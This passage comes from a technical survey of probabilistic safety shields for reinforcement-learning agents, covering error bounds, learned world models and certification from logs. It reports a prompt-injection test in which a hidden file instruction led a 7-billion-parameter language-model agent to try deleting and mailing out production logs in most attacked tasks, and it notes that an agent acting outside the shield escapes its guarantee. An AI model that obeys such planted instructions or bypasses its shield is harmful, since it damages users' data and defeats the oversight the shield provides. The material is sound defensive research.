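A bound above 1 gives no information, because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. The bound is proportional to h/√n, so a horizon ten times as long needs 100 times as much data for the same accuracy. Even the bound of 0.071 over ten steps requires 20 million recorded transitions, for a model that a computer could solve exactly in a fraction of a second.

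The worst-case model in a robust calculation can be further from the true model than the estimate is. The uncertainty set extends a distance β around the estimate in every direction, so if the true model and the worst-case model lie at opposite edges, they are 2β apart. Baheri and Wei prove that the worst-case risk can therefore exceed the true risk by up to hβ, twice the earlier bound. As long as the set contains the true model, the robust calculation never understates the risk.

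The bound of hβ/2 is nearly exact for small errors when the same hazard is present at every step. Suppose a model trained on 1,000 samples per row assigns zero probability to an accident whose true probability is 7.1 per cent per step, or β/2. The true risk over ten steps is 52 per cent, compared with a bound of 71 per cent. On the belt, the bound is much too high. Lowering q from 0.5 to 0.3 is an L1 error of 0.4, which gives a bound of 1 over five steps, but it adds only about 14 percentage points to the risk at B1.

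#### Intervals and L1 sets

Many robust shields give each successor its own probability interval instead of limiting the L1 distance for the whole row. With three successors, intervals based on Hoeffding's inequality allow exactly the same margin as the L1 formula, 0.071 at 1,000 samples. With ten successors, the margin is 0.075 for each interval and 0.087 for the L1 set. But the L1 set limits the total probability that nature can move, while the intervals limit each successor separately. If five of the ten successors are dangerous, nature may be able to raise the probabilities of all five at once, moving 0.38 in total.

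Intervals can be much tighter than the L1 set for rare events. For robust shielding, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use Clopper–Pearson intervals, which come from the exact distribution of the counts and become narrow when an outcome hardly ever occurs. If an accident is a listed successor in the three-successor example but never happened in 1,000 trials, a Clopper–Pearson interval limits its probability to 1.0 per cent per step, compared with 7.1 per cent for the L1 set. Over ten steps, the worst-case risk is about 10 per cent instead of 52 per cent. Ten times as much data would reduce the ten-step L1 risk only to about 20 per cent.

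#### Why a poor model favours a short plan, and why safety is different

Research on planning for reward has a similar result, known as the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh (2002) introduced in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. In a common modern version, rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent discounts the future by a factor γ. An L1 error of β then changes the value of a policy by at most

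γβ / (2(1 − γ)²).

The quantity 1/(1 − γ) acts as a horizon, which is 100 steps when γ is 0.99. The error in the value can grow with the square of the horizon, because each step can misplace β/2 of the probability and each misplacement can affect all later reward. The error in a risk grows only in proportion to the horizon, because a risk cannot exceed 1 however long the horizon is.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) conclude in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that an agent with little data can do better by planning with a smaller γ than the one used to judge its performance. The smaller γ neglects some later rewards, but it also makes the agent rely less on distant predictions. The best planning horizon is therefore short when data are scarce and lengthens as the model improves. They compare this to overfitting, because planning further ahead allows more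 policies to be optimal under some model, which gives errors in the estimated model more chances to make a bad policy look best.

This advice does not apply directly to a safety test, because an agent that neglects a distant accident can enter a state it cannot escape, whereas neglecting a distant reward just loses it some performance. With a poor model, a long robust look-ahead will reject many safe states, but the designer can at least infer from this that the data are insufficient.

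### Missing successors

All these bounds assume that the model lists every successor. Suppose the floor at S can give way and drop the agent into the acid, but the designer has watched an agent stand there for 100 steps without an accident and so has recorded S as its own only successor. Because the model omits the fall, every elimination pass keeps S, and a look-ahead of any length gives it a risk of zero.

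A hundred trials without an accident are weak evidence of safety. If the chance of an accident were 3 per cent per step, 100 trials would still pass without one about 5 per cent of the time, so the data rule out only risks above 3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. At 3 per cent per step, an agent that stands on S for 50 steps has a 78 per cent chance of ending in the acid. The designer would need about 15,000 trials without an accident, for this one state and action, to lower the upper bound on the 50-step risk to 1 per cent.

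One remedy is to ask the designer to list every state that could follow each action. The guarantee survives extra entries but fails if the list omits a real successor. Baheri and Wei report that listing every state as a possible successor roughly doubles β on their test grid. If the designer guards against omissions by listing an unsafe state as a possible successor of every action, the robust calculation gives that state some probability at every step. If no probability of harm is allowed, the robust safe set is then empty.

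Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also consider a designer who has no such list. They point out that even very many trials cannot prove that a transition is absent, so they follow the common practice of assuming that every real transition has at least some minimum probability, p_min. If the lower limits on the observed successors' probabilities add up to more than 1 − p_min, the remaining probability is too small for another successor. With a p_min of 1 per cent and 95 per cent confidence, about 370 identical outcomes rule out a second successor for a single state and action. Covering a whole model takes more trials, because the permitted chance of error must be divided among all possible transitions.

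The p_min assumption excludes rare accidents in advance. If a component fails once in a million uses, a p_min of 1 per cent is false, and 370 uses will almost never include a failure that would reveal the error. The method therefore suits a board game or a machine with a few known kinds of behaviour better than a system in which the worst accidents are also the rarest.

Other studies assume that the designer knows which transitions exist and has to learn only their probabilities. Brorholt and colleagues, in their work on adaptive shielding, call this much more realistic than assuming that the probabilities are known. The assumption is reasonable for a grid world, where an agent can slip only to a neighbouring square. For software or road traffic, the designer may not know about every transition.

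### Certifying an agent from its logs

Baheri and Wei apply these ideas to AI agents built on language models. Such an agent acts through tool calls, which are requests to run a program, for example to read or delete a file. Some calls cannot be undone. The agent's full history is a transcript that can grow without limit, so Baheri and Wei instead represent each state by a short list of yes-or-no facts, called predicates. A state might record whether the agent has permission to write, whether it is in a protected directory, and whether a destructive call has already happened. The actions are types of tool call, plus HALT, which hands control to a human and ends the task.

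They assume that HALT is always available and always safe. Every state that is not already unsafe therefore belongs to the robust safe set, since the agent can stop there. Membership alone says nothing about which tool calls to allow. Baheri and Wei instead calculate the worst that could happen if the agent were free to choose any permitted action:

V̄ₖ(s) = max over permitted actions a, max over admissible P, of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V̄ₖ₋₁(s′).

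The robust recursion given at the start took the minimum over actions because it computed the lowest risk that any policy could achieve. Here the maximum is appropriate because nobody can predict what a language model will do, and its owner may replace it within months. If V̄ is at most ε at the starting state after T updates, then, with confidence 1 − δ, any agent that keeps to the permitted actions has a risk of at most ε during a task of T steps. The certificate therefore remains valid when the language model is replaced.

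To build the shield, a program starts by permitting every action in every state, then removes these permissions one at a time until the certified risk is within the budget. It gives priority to removals that greatly reduce the risk and have little effect on a useful agent. A shield that permits only HALT always meets the budget, so the program can always return a certified shield, though it may not be useful.

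The agent that produced the logs chose its actions in response to what it saw. If it stopped using an action after a bad result, the number of recorded outcomes depends on the outcomes themselves, and the usual formulas do not apply. Baheri and Wei decide how many outcomes to use for each row before looking at the logs, and discard any extra. A row with too few outcomes gets the widest possible uncertainty set, which allows any probabilities over its listed successors. An unfamiliar action therefore counts as dangerous if one of those successors could lead to harm.

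#### A grid with known probabilities

They first tested the method on a problem where they could calculate the true risk. An agent crosses a 7 by 7 grid with an unsafe block of nine squares in the middle, has 16 steps, and slips on 16 per cent of its moves. From 12,000 logged runs and a risk budget of 10 per cent, the program built a shield with a certified risk of 7.2 per cent. The exact worst-case risk was 0.9 per cent. In another test, with 100 datasets at each of two sizes, the true risk never exceeded the certified risk or the budget.

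The general bound of hβ/2 would be uninformative here, because with about 670 outcomes per row it exceeds 1 over 16 steps. The certificate is much tighter, probably because the shield prevents moves towards the unsafe block, so that most errors in the model no longer matter. However, the shield blocked 50.5 per cent of the available state-action pairs, and it would have blocked only 25.5 per cent if the method could have used all the logged outcomes. About half of the blocking was therefore needed to get a valid guarantee from logs that the designer did not control.

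#### A hazard that never appears in the logs

The next test used a simulated file system. The agent had ten tool calls in which to obtain confirmation and then make an authorized change to production files. It could do harm by giving itself write permission too early and then writing or deleting, or by deleting files elsewhere and then sending data out. The program learned from logs of 4,000 runs by a competent scripted agent, which never did either. Baheri and Wei built five kinds of shield from these logs and ran each against an agent that was trying to cause harm. The table gives averages over 200 repetitions.

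| Shield | Certified risk | Risk with a hostile agent | State-action pairs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate of the probabilities | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.0% |
| Certificate for the logged agent only | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.0% |
| Block anything seen fewer than 10 times | none | 0.00 | 80.2% |
| Bayesian estimate | 0.00 | 0.00 | 8.3% |
| Robust | 0.00 | 0.00 | 4.2% |

The shield based on the best estimate assigned zero probability to the unseen hazards, so it certified a system that a hostile agent could always exploit. The robust shield blocked only four of the 96 state-action pairs and made the same agent harmless. A competent agent completed its task 99 per cent of the time under all five shields, so robustness did not lower its success rate in this case.

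The robust shield could do this because the designers had listed the unsafe states as possible successors in the model, even though the harm was missing from the logs. They used the data only to estimate the probabilities. If they had not thought of the route through deleting and sending, the shield would have had no basis for blocking it.

#### Tests with language models

Baheri and Wei then applied a robust shield built from the scripted agent's logs to seven controllers: the scripted agent itself, and three small Qwen2.5 language models that were each run at two settings of randomness. Every controller attempted 150 tasks. In 39 of them, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. When the shield blocked a call, the language model could try again, but four blocked calls in a row ended the task.

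None of the 1,050 tasks run with the shield ended in harm, whereas between 0 and 84.7 per cent of a controller's tasks did without it. With 95 per cent confidence, the risk with the shield is at most about 2 per cent for each controller and 0.29 per cent on average across controllers. At the less random setting, the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, followed the hidden instruction and caused harm in 31 of its 39 attacked tasks. The shield prevented harm in all 31 by blocking only the injected deletions, and the model still completed 55.3 per cent of its tasks.

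The shield raised the 3-billion-parameter model's success rate from 3.3 to 38.7 per cent. This model tended to change its permissions before it had confirmation, and after a refusal it went back to the step it had skipped. At its less random setting, the smallest model always began with a forbidden call and never completed a task.

The certified risk in this sandbox was already zero, so the theory predicts a result of zero. The 1,050 tasks mainly check that the software enforces the shield and that the list of successors is correct, in an environment the researchers wrote themselves. A real file system would be a much harder test of that list. The guarantee also covers only actions that pass through the shield, so it would not cover an agent that found another way to act.

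#### What the certificate assumes

The method assumes that harm is permanent, that stopping is safe, and that the environment responds to a call the same way whichever agent makes it. Stopping may not be safe for every task, since an agent that halts halfway through moving a database could leave it damaged.

Baheri and Wei look most closely at the assumption that the predicates contain everything in the history that affects what happens next. If the predicates leave something out, the same action in the same state may have different outcome probabilities depending on how the agent got there. If the largest L1 difference between these probabilities is η, the certified risk rises by at most Tη/2 over T steps, for the same reason that an error of β adds β/2 per step. A designer who relies on this bound for a ten-step task with a risk budget of 5 per cent needs η to be at most 0.01, even if the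 certified risk is otherwise zero. The risk does not rise if the shield blocks every listed route to harm, because the misplaced probability then cannot fall on a harmful outcome.

Baheri and Wei tested the assumption by checking whether the next state still depended on the previous one. In the sandbox, none of the 15 rows with enough data showed a significant dependence. When they deleted the predicate that records confirmation, four of the seven testable rows showed one. The largest difference with the full predicates was 0.08. If real, it would add about 0.4 to the risk over ten steps, but it could equally be noise, because randomly shuffled data produced differences of up to about 0.20. They conclude that such a test can refute a set of predicates but cannot certify one.

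### How much data a robust shield needs

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared four shields in six environments: two versions each of media streaming, a grid world with bombs, and Pacman. The first shield used the true probabilities, and the second treated the observed frequencies as exact. The other two were robust shields that used Clopper–Pearson intervals. One was given the list of transitions, and the other was given only p_min. All but the first shield used between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair, and the robust shields had an overall confidence of 95 per cent.

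With small and moderate samples, the shields based on observed frequencies often failed to reach the required probability of safety, although their agents tended to earn high rewards. The robust shields met the requirement wherever the researchers could build them. In the slippery version of Pacman, small samples produced uncertainty sets so wide that no policy met the requirement in the worst case, so the researchers could not build a robust shield. With somewhat more data, the agents with robust shields were much safer than required and earned less reward. As the samples grew, their rewards approached those of agents whose shield had the true probabilities.

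Each measured safety rate came from only 15 episodes, averaged over three training runs. A policy that causes a violation in one episode out of 20 would have a 46 per cent chance of completing 15 episodes without any. The safety guarantee therefore depends on the proof, and the experiments are more informative about how much data the method needs.

Leaving out variables that do not affect safety reduces the number of samples needed as well as the computing time. One of the streaming environments has 44,440 possible observations, but the level of the data buffer affects only the reward. Without it, the safety model has 2,222 states. At 20,000 samples for each of two actions, this model still needs about 89 million samples, compared with about 1.8 billion for the full model. The method also needs a simulator that can start from any state, which is not available in settings such as hospitals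 or roads.

Their bound on the lost reward resembles the trade-off Jiang and colleagues describe. In the proof, an agent follows the best safe policy for T steps and then switches to one that is safe under the whole uncertainty set. Switching later preserves more reward, but the error in the model builds up in proportion to T, and the agent has to give up some reward to compensate. The best T therefore grows as the model improves.

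#### Learning from a fixed dataset

When experiments are too dangerous or expensive, an agent may have to learn only from records of an existing policy. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) add a robust shield to two methods for this problem. One method keeps the old policy's behaviour where data are scarce and improves on it elsewhere. This is safe only if the old policy was safe, so the researchers also apply the shield to the old policy, dividing the probability of each forbidden action equally among the permitted ones.

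Their shield uses intervals from Hoeffding's inequality and a known list of transitions. They tested it on three small problems and a version of Pacman with about 118,000 states. For each setting, they repeated the whole process 1,000 times, with a new dataset each time, and reported the average result and the average of the worst ten runs.

The shielded methods did better on both measures when data were scarce. In Pacman, the worst ten shielded runs had a better average than all the unshielded runs at every dataset size. With enough data, the shielded and unshielded methods generally reached similar rewards, so the loss of reward from robustness was temporary here. The loss was still visible in Frozen Lake, where an agent has to cross a grid without falling into a hole. With small datasets, the shielded agents learned to avoid the holes but did not reach the goal. The unshielded agents did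 not reach it either, and their policies included unsafe actions.

The study measures safety indirectly, through average reward. Unsafe states carry negative rewards in all four problems and safe states never do, so a negative average means that a policy sometimes reaches an unsafe state. A policy with a positive average may still reach unsafe states, because rewards from good runs can outweigh the negative rewards from a few bad ones.

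The theorem behind the shield also requires at least one action in every state to meet the risk threshold. Where none does, Galesloot and colleagues permit the safest action and any others that are nearly as safe. The shield probably used this fallback often in Pacman, where the threshold was 1 per cent. With 118,000 states and four actions, their formula gives an interval accurate to within one percentage point only after more than 80,000 visits to a state-action pair. The good results in Pacman are therefore more likely to come from ranking actions by their worst-case risk than from applying a certified threshold.

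### Pessimism and optimism while learning

When an agent learns as it acts, the shield also affects which data it collects. An action that the agent has hardly tried has a wide interval, so its worst-case risk is high and a robust shield blocks it. The agent then gathers no more data about the action, and the interval stays wide even if the action is safe.

Brorholt and colleagues compare pessimistic shields, which assume the worst probabilities in each interval, with optimistic ones, which assume the best. If the estimated risk of an action is between 10 and 30 per cent and the limit is 20 per cent, a pessimistic shield blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it. The optimistic shield lets the agent learn more but may allow accidents, and it becomes stricter if further evidence shows that actions are too risky.

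The pessimistic shields did not always produce the safer final policy. In the aircraft environment, the agent first found an imperfect route and used it often. This narrowed the intervals along that route, so the route looked safer than those the agent had barely explored, and the shield later forced the agent to stay on it. An optimistic shield allowed the agent to try other routes. If the intervals contain the true values, pessimism guarantees that the agent's true risk is no higher than the calculated risk, but not that the agent will discover the safest policy.

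In most of these experiments, the researchers used a method that narrows the intervals quickly but does not guarantee that they contain the true probabilities. Intervals with a statistical guarantee needed more data and were sometimes still too wide for the shield to find any action that met its threshold.

To keep the agent from getting stuck, Brorholt and colleagues let it ignore the shield on 5 per cent of its steps and choose at random from all actions. This helped it find better routes in the gravity environment and in one where an ant has to get past a predator. Ignoring the shield also means safety cannot be guaranteed during training, when the agent may be operating in the real world.

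How often the shield is updated with new data also affects reward and safety, but the effect depends on the environment. In the gravity environment, with updates every 250 episodes, the final policies were never unsafe but earned an average reward of −2.32. With updates every 2,000 episodes, the average reward rose to 12.92, but 8.2 per cent of runs were unsafe. In the predator environment, the more frequent updates led to both a lower reward and more unsafe runs.

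The gravity environment also gives a rough breakdown of the reward lost to robustness. Without a shield, agents earned 30.35, but 99.2 per cent of their runs were unsafe. At the 100-step horizon, a shield with the true probabilities reduced the reward to 19.86 and the learning shield reduced it to 8.27, for about the same level of safety. Acting safely lowered the reward by about 10.5 points even with perfect knowledge, and having to learn the probabilities lowered it by another 11.6, which is the only part of the loss that better data could recover.

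## Experiments with learned models in games and simulated robots

The shields in the previous section estimate probabilities by counting outcomes, so the agent has to visit the same states many times. A walking robot almost never returns to exactly the same posture, and a game seen as images has too many possible screens to list. For such problems, researchers train a neural network to predict the next state from the current state and action. The network can make predictions for states it has never seen, but usually with no guarantee of accuracy.

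### How prediction errors compound

To look several steps ahead, the program feeds each prediction back into the network as the starting point for the next, so a small error in one prediction changes the input to the next. After a few steps, the network may be predicting from a state unlike any in its training data, where it is less accurate. Thomas and colleagues cite this compounding error as a reason to keep predictions short.

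Suppose a network's prediction of a robot's position gains one centimetre of error at every step. If the errors simply add up, the prediction is off by 15 centimetres after 15 steps and 30 centimetres after 30. But some movements amplify errors, as when a robot leans slightly too far and starts to fall. If each step also enlarges the existing error by 20 per cent, the error is 7 centimetres after five steps, 72 centimetres after 15 and nearly 12 metres after 30.

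The earlier bound of hβ/2 is not useful here because it compares the probabilities of exact outcomes. If the motion is deterministic, a prediction off by a millimetre counts as completely wrong.

A plain look-ahead that uses a learned model can produce false rejections as well as false acceptances, because the model may predict a fall that would not happen or miss one that would. Looking further ahead still reveals more delayed harm, but the later predictions are less reliable.

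### Training on imagined accidents

Thomas and colleagues use their network to train the agent but do not check its actions as it runs, because planning at every step may be too slow for controlling a robot. Their algorithm, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), takes states that the agent has visited, predicts ten steps from each, and adds the predictions to the training data. An agent that enters an unsafe state, whether real or predicted, receives a reward of −C at every step from then on.

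The penalty C has to outweigh anything the agent could gain on the way to an accident. At best, an agent that takes an unsafe action collects the maximum reward, r_max, for H* steps and then −C forever, where H* is the assumed limit on how long inevitable harm can take to arrive. At worst, an agent that stays safe collects the minimum reward, r_min, forever. Comparing the two discounted totals gives

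C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H* − r_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and the experiments' discount factor of 0.99, C must exceed about 0.11 if H* is 10, 1.7 if H* is 100, and 23,000 if H* is 1,000. If the designer underestimates H*, the agent may still prefer a long, rewarding route that ends in an accident.

#### The theorem and the algorithm

This argument assumes that the agent knows the true value of every action. To allow for an imperfect model, Thomas and colleagues let the model predict a set of possible next states and assume the worst of them. For a state that is not yet unsafe, the value of an action is

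Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · min over predicted s′, max over actions a′, of Q(s′, a′).

If the set always contains the true next state, Q never overestimates how well the agent can do. An unsafe action then scores below r_min/(1 − γ), the value of receiving the minimum reward forever. If any action scores at least that much, the agent can safely choose the one with the highest score. Far from the training data, the set may have to be very large to include the true next state. Every action may then score below this threshold, in which case the theorem does not guarantee that any of them is safe.

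The algorithm Thomas and colleagues tested trains several networks on the same data and averages over their predictions instead of assuming the worst, because they found that averaging worked better. They suspect that assuming the worst made the agent too cautious to explore. The theorem therefore does not cover the agents in the experiments. Taking the worst of the networks' predictions would not have met the theorem's condition either, since a few predicted points in a continuous space will almost never include the exact next state. Networks trained on the same data may also share mistakes.

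In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random transitions, in which the penalty must make the agent avoid any action with a risk of at least p. They assume that such an action causes harm within H steps with probability at least q. For rewards between 0 and 1, no penalty, however large, satisfies the resulting inequalities, because they require qγᴴ to be greater than p and, as Thomas and colleagues note, q cannot exceed p.

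#### Four simulated robots

The experiments, first published in 2021, used a one-legged hopper, a two-legged "half-cheetah", a four-legged ant and a humanoid. Each robot earned rewards for moving forward. A violation was a fall or, for the cheetah, touching the ground with its head. The researchers removed the usual reward for staying upright because the robots would have learned from it to avoid falls without any safety method.

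In five training runs per method, SMBPO matched or exceeded the rewards of four safe-learning methods that had no predictive model, with a fraction of their total violations. Without the penalty, it learned about as fast but had more violations. A larger penalty reduced violations further but slowed learning.

SMBPO's choice of ten steps over five, mentioned earlier, is weak evidence of how far ahead a safety test should look. SMBPO also learns long-term values, so the penalty for a fall can affect its estimates for states more than ten steps earlier. A shield with a ten-step test would not account for accidents more than ten steps ahead.

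### Checking imagined futures before acting

*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) presents latent shielding, which uses a learned model as a shield. The method builds on Dreamer, an agent that compresses its past observations into a short list of numbers called a latent state. Dreamer learns to predict the next latent state, so it can simulate a future without generating every image. Latent shielding adds a network that predicts whether a latent state is a violation.

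Before each action, the shield samples up to 20 futures. Each begins with the proposed action and continues with the agent's usual policy, plus a little random noise. If the share of futures with a predicted violation exceeds a threshold, the shield tries other actions, and if none passes, it picks one at random. The threshold was about 15 per cent by the end of training, so with ten samples the shield would block an action only if at least two futures contained a predicted violation. Even with a perfect model, an action with a 30 per cent risk of violation would pass about 15 per cent of the time.

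The experiments covered two tasks. In the first, an agent sees a grid as an image and has to move through it while avoiding red squares. The layout is either fixed or newly generated. In the second, a car has to stop as close as possible to a cliff edge, but its controls sometimes stick and repeat the previous action. Dreamer trained on imagined futures of 15 steps, but the shield looked only two steps ahead in the grid task and six in the car task. For comparison, the experiments also included a bounded-prescience shield with access to the real simulator. The table gives averages over five trained agents.

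| Task | Test violations per episode: no shield | Learned model | Real simulator | Training violations: no shield | Learned model | Real simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed layout | 2.25 | 0.30 | 0 | 2,306 | 1,262 | 0 |
| Grid, new layouts | 33.7 | 4.50 | 0 | 15,309 | 14,018 | 0 |
| Car, controls stick 10% of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 58 | 24 |
| Car, controls stick 50% of the time | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 158 | 92 | 80 |

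The grid results measure the errors of the learned model almost directly, because an agent in the grid can always stay where it is, so a short horizon cannot explain the violations that remained. They must come from wrong predictions, too few samples, or the random choice made when every action looked unsafe. With new layouts, the agent still entered a red square on about 0.9 per cent of its steps, 15 times as often as with a fixed layout.

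The shield helped less during training, partly because the researchers left it off at first. They did this because an untrained network might label every state unsafe. The shield would then keep the agent from exploring, and the network would never get the data to correct its mistake. In the fixed grid, agents that started without the shield earned more reward over the first 100 episodes than agents that started with it.

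An agent protected by the exact shield never entered a red square, and its network predicted future images less accurately, possibly because it had no experience of such squares. A learned shield normally has to be trained on some violations before it can predict them. Violations are harmless in a simulator, but training a shield for a real robot would require records of past accidents or a safe way to stage them.

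### A learned critic at the end of the look-ahead

In *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) tried to look further ahead without relying on longer predictions. They used DreamerV3, a later version of Dreamer, on five Atari games. Their shield samples 512 futures of 15 steps each. The agent repeats each action for four frames, so 15 steps cover one second of play.

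To extend the check to 30 steps, they trained networks called safety critics, which estimate the harm that would follow the last predicted state. The shield accepts the agent's action if at least 99 per cent of the futures look safe, so no more than five of the 512 may fail. This threshold is meant to keep the true risk below 10 per cent, with a margin of nine percentage points for errors. Otherwise, a backup policy trained only to avoid violations takes over.

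#### Why a critic is weaker than a terminal set

Unlike a proven terminal set, a critic gives only an estimate, which can err in either direction. It is applied to the last predicted state, where compounding error is greatest. It also estimates the danger of following the agent's current policy, which changes throughout training. It may therefore rate a state as dangerous only because the agent would act badly there, even though the backup policy could easily keep the agent safe.

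Goodall and Belardinelli train two critics and use the lower of their two danger estimates to keep the shield from being too cautious. This reduces false rejections but makes false acceptances more likely.

Even a perfectly accurate critic can cause false acceptances, because it gives an average cost. The shield counts a future as unsafe if its discounted cost is at least that of a violation that is certain to happen at step 30. With a discount factor of 0.99, this threshold is about 0.75C, where C is the cost of an immediate violation. Suppose the last predicted state has a 50 per cent chance of a violation at the next step and is otherwise safe. The critic adds a cost of about 0.5C, so the future counts as safe. If all 512 futures end in such a state, the shield estimates the risk as zero when it is 50 per cent.

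#### What the sample-size guarantee requires

Goodall and Belardinelli prove a guarantee for the estimated risk. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is within ε of the true risk if the number of sampled futures, m, satisfies

m ≥ (2/ε²) · ln(2/δ).

With the ε of 0.09 used in the experiments, 512 futures give only about 75 per cent confidence in each check. Reaching 95 per cent would take 911 futures. If the shield could sample from the true dynamics, a weaker condition would apply, and 512 futures would give more than 99.9 per cent confidence.

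The guarantee also requires an accurate model. At each step and in every state, the model may put at most ε/n of the probability on the wrong outcomes, where n is the horizon. For ε = 0.09 and 30 steps, this is 0.3 per cent. The proof bounds the resulting error in the risk at ε/2, or 4.5 percentage points, but this bound is too low. A model that misses a hazard of 0.3 per cent per step understates the 30-step risk by 8.6 points.

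Halving the permitted error to 0.15 per cent per step repairs the proof. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) gives a later version for continuous states, with a condition that implies this stricter limit.

It is much harder to show that a model is this accurate. For models based on counts, the 2023 paper gives the number of trials needed. In a grid world with four actions and four possible next squares, an error of 0.3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence requires about 11.5 million trials of each action in each state. The whole training run for each Atari game had only 10 million steps. For models that learn from images, the paper proves that DreamerV3's training reduces an upper bound on the error, but this doesn't show how small the error becomes.

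### Violations in games and simulated vehicles

The Atari tests compared three versions of DreamerV3: one without a shield, one with a penalty that adjusts automatically when the agent breaks the safety rules, and one with the shield. Each game had its own rules, such as not crashing the car in Enduro. The table gives the total violations during training and the best score.

| Game | Violations: no shield | Automatic penalty | Shield | Best score: no shield | Shield |
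|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 | 14,738 | 44,467 |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 | 24 | 24 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 | 2,369 | 2,367 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 | 97,000 | 117,200 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 | 4,860 | 145,550 |

The shield reduced violations in every game, by between 21 per cent in Enduro and 97 per cent in Kung-Fu Master, without any real loss of score. Any higher scores are probably due to the choice of rules, since a player who avoids being hit also tends to play for longer. In Enduro, two older agents with no safety method and no predictive model had fewer violations than the shielded agent. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

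These totals include early training, when the model, the critics and the backup policy had learned little. They also combine failures in which the shield accepted a dangerous action with failures in which it correctly rejected one but handed over to a backup policy that couldn't prevent the harm.

#### When the agent and the shield compete for control

Goodall and Belardinelli (2024) tested the shield on simulated vehicles that use camera images to drive to a goal while avoiding hazards. At first, performance varied widely between runs. They suspect that the agent kept proposing a direct route through a hazard while the backup policy kept braking, so neither could complete its plan. To prevent this, they added a penalty for predicted violations to the agent's training.

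The next table compares the simplest version of this method with DreamerV3 using an automatic penalty and no shield. The results are averages over five runs of 1 million steps, or 1.5 million for the harder point-robot task.

| Task | Violations: automatic penalty | Violations: shield | Return: automatic penalty | Return: shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, easier | 24,996 | 9,354 | 19.15 | 17.32 |
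| Point robot, harder | 52,157 | 29,720 | 15.78 | 10.64 |
| Car | 28,639 | 11,423 | 11.23 | 8.87 |

The shield cut violations by 43 to 63 per cent, but the agents learned more slowly and earned less reward. In the easier task, the shielded robot still had a violation about once every 107 steps. When the researchers extended training on this task to 10 million steps, the simple penalty appeared to become unstable. Two versions that also give less weight to rewards from unsafe behaviour remained stable.

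### Testing whether the agent can still recover

Goodall and Belardinelli's earlier shields test what would happen if the agent kept following its own policy. Like the forward-simulation rules described above, they don't check whether the backup policy could still prevent harm, so they may switch to it too late or too early.

The shield in *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) instead estimates the risk if the agent takes the proposed action and the backup policy then takes over permanently, and it allows the action only if this risk is small enough. This is much closer to testing whether the next state belongs to the safe set. With a poor backup policy, the shield rejects many safe actions, but RECREG trains the policy to make harm as unlikely as possible. In a finite MDP, the policy approaches the best one available, and the shield comes to accept every action that the risk limit allows.

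RECREG also trains the agent not to propose actions that the shield would block, by giving those actions a value of zero. This works if rewards are never negative, because a blocked action then never has a higher value than a permitted one.

#### Dividing the permitted risk

To limit the total risk over a run, RECREG gives each step a risk allowance, and the allowances add up to at most ε, the permitted risk for the whole run. According to the paper, this keeps the total within ε if the backup policy alone would do so from the start. But the conditions leave out risk that the backup policy cannot avoid.

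For example, suppose the limit is 5 per cent over two steps, with an allowance of 2.5 per cent for each. The first step has an unavoidable risk of 4 per cent. At the second, the agent can choose between a harmless action and one with a 2 per cent risk. The backup policy alone meets the limit, and the shield allows the risky action because 2 per cent is within the second allowance. The total risk is then about 5.9 per cent. In general, the total can approach but not exceed 2ε. The paper also describes a running budget that subtracts the immediate risk of every step. Here it would leave about 1 per cent for the second step and block the risky action.

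Very small allowances are also hard to check with a learned model. One formula in the paper covers runs of unlimited length by shrinking the allowance at each step. If the total allowance is 5 per cent, the allowance at the hundredth step is about three in a million. Confirming such a low risk with 95 per cent confidence would take about a million sampled futures without a violation, even if the model were perfect.

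RECREG also relies on a version of the H* assumption. If an action's long-run risk exceeds the allowance, its risk within H* steps must already exceed it. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest raising the horizon until the agent is as safe as required. A designer can do this in a simulator by counting violations, but on a real machine each trial might cause an accident.

#### Results in small environments and in Seaquest

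In small environments with a countable number of states, RECREG's average safety over ten training runs reached the required level in almost every case. Most of the shortfalls were in the larger state spaces. These tests included versions that learned the transition probabilities or the risks from experience.

In another test, RECREG used the true probabilities and was compared with the earlier shield by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, which also limits total risk. RECREG earned higher returns in all four environments. In media streaming, its measured safety was 95.1 per cent, below the required 96 per cent, though the difference was within the reported uncertainty. The earlier shield reached 99.0 per cent there.

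For larger problems, RECREG uses DreamerV3 and samples futures from its learned model. Goodall and Belardinelli tested this version on Seaquest, a game in which a submarine rescues divers, with two sets of rules. The first forbids being hit, running out of oxygen, or surfacing without a diver. The second requires the submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. To check this rule, the shield must track how long a diver has been aboard. In small environments, RECREG adds a counter for this to the state, while in Seaquest the network has to learn to track the time.

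Over five runs, RECREG earned more reward than both the 2023 shield and DreamerV3 with an automatic penalty, and its violation rate was low under both sets of rules. The first set is a weak test of the shield because its rules are close to good play, and DreamerV3 rarely violated them even without a safety method. The second set is more demanding because following it can conflict with collecting more points. As with the earlier shields, the guarantee holds in Seaquest only if the learned model is accurate enough.

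## Look-ahead safety checks for language-model agents

Language-model agents open files, run commands, send messages and change settings, and a single command can do lasting damage. Developers protect these agents with guardrails, which *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) describes as checking either the prompt a model receives or its output before anyone sees or executes it. A guardrail that can block an agent's actions is called a shield, and some recent ones also try to predict an action's consequences.

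### Why the exact set is out of reach

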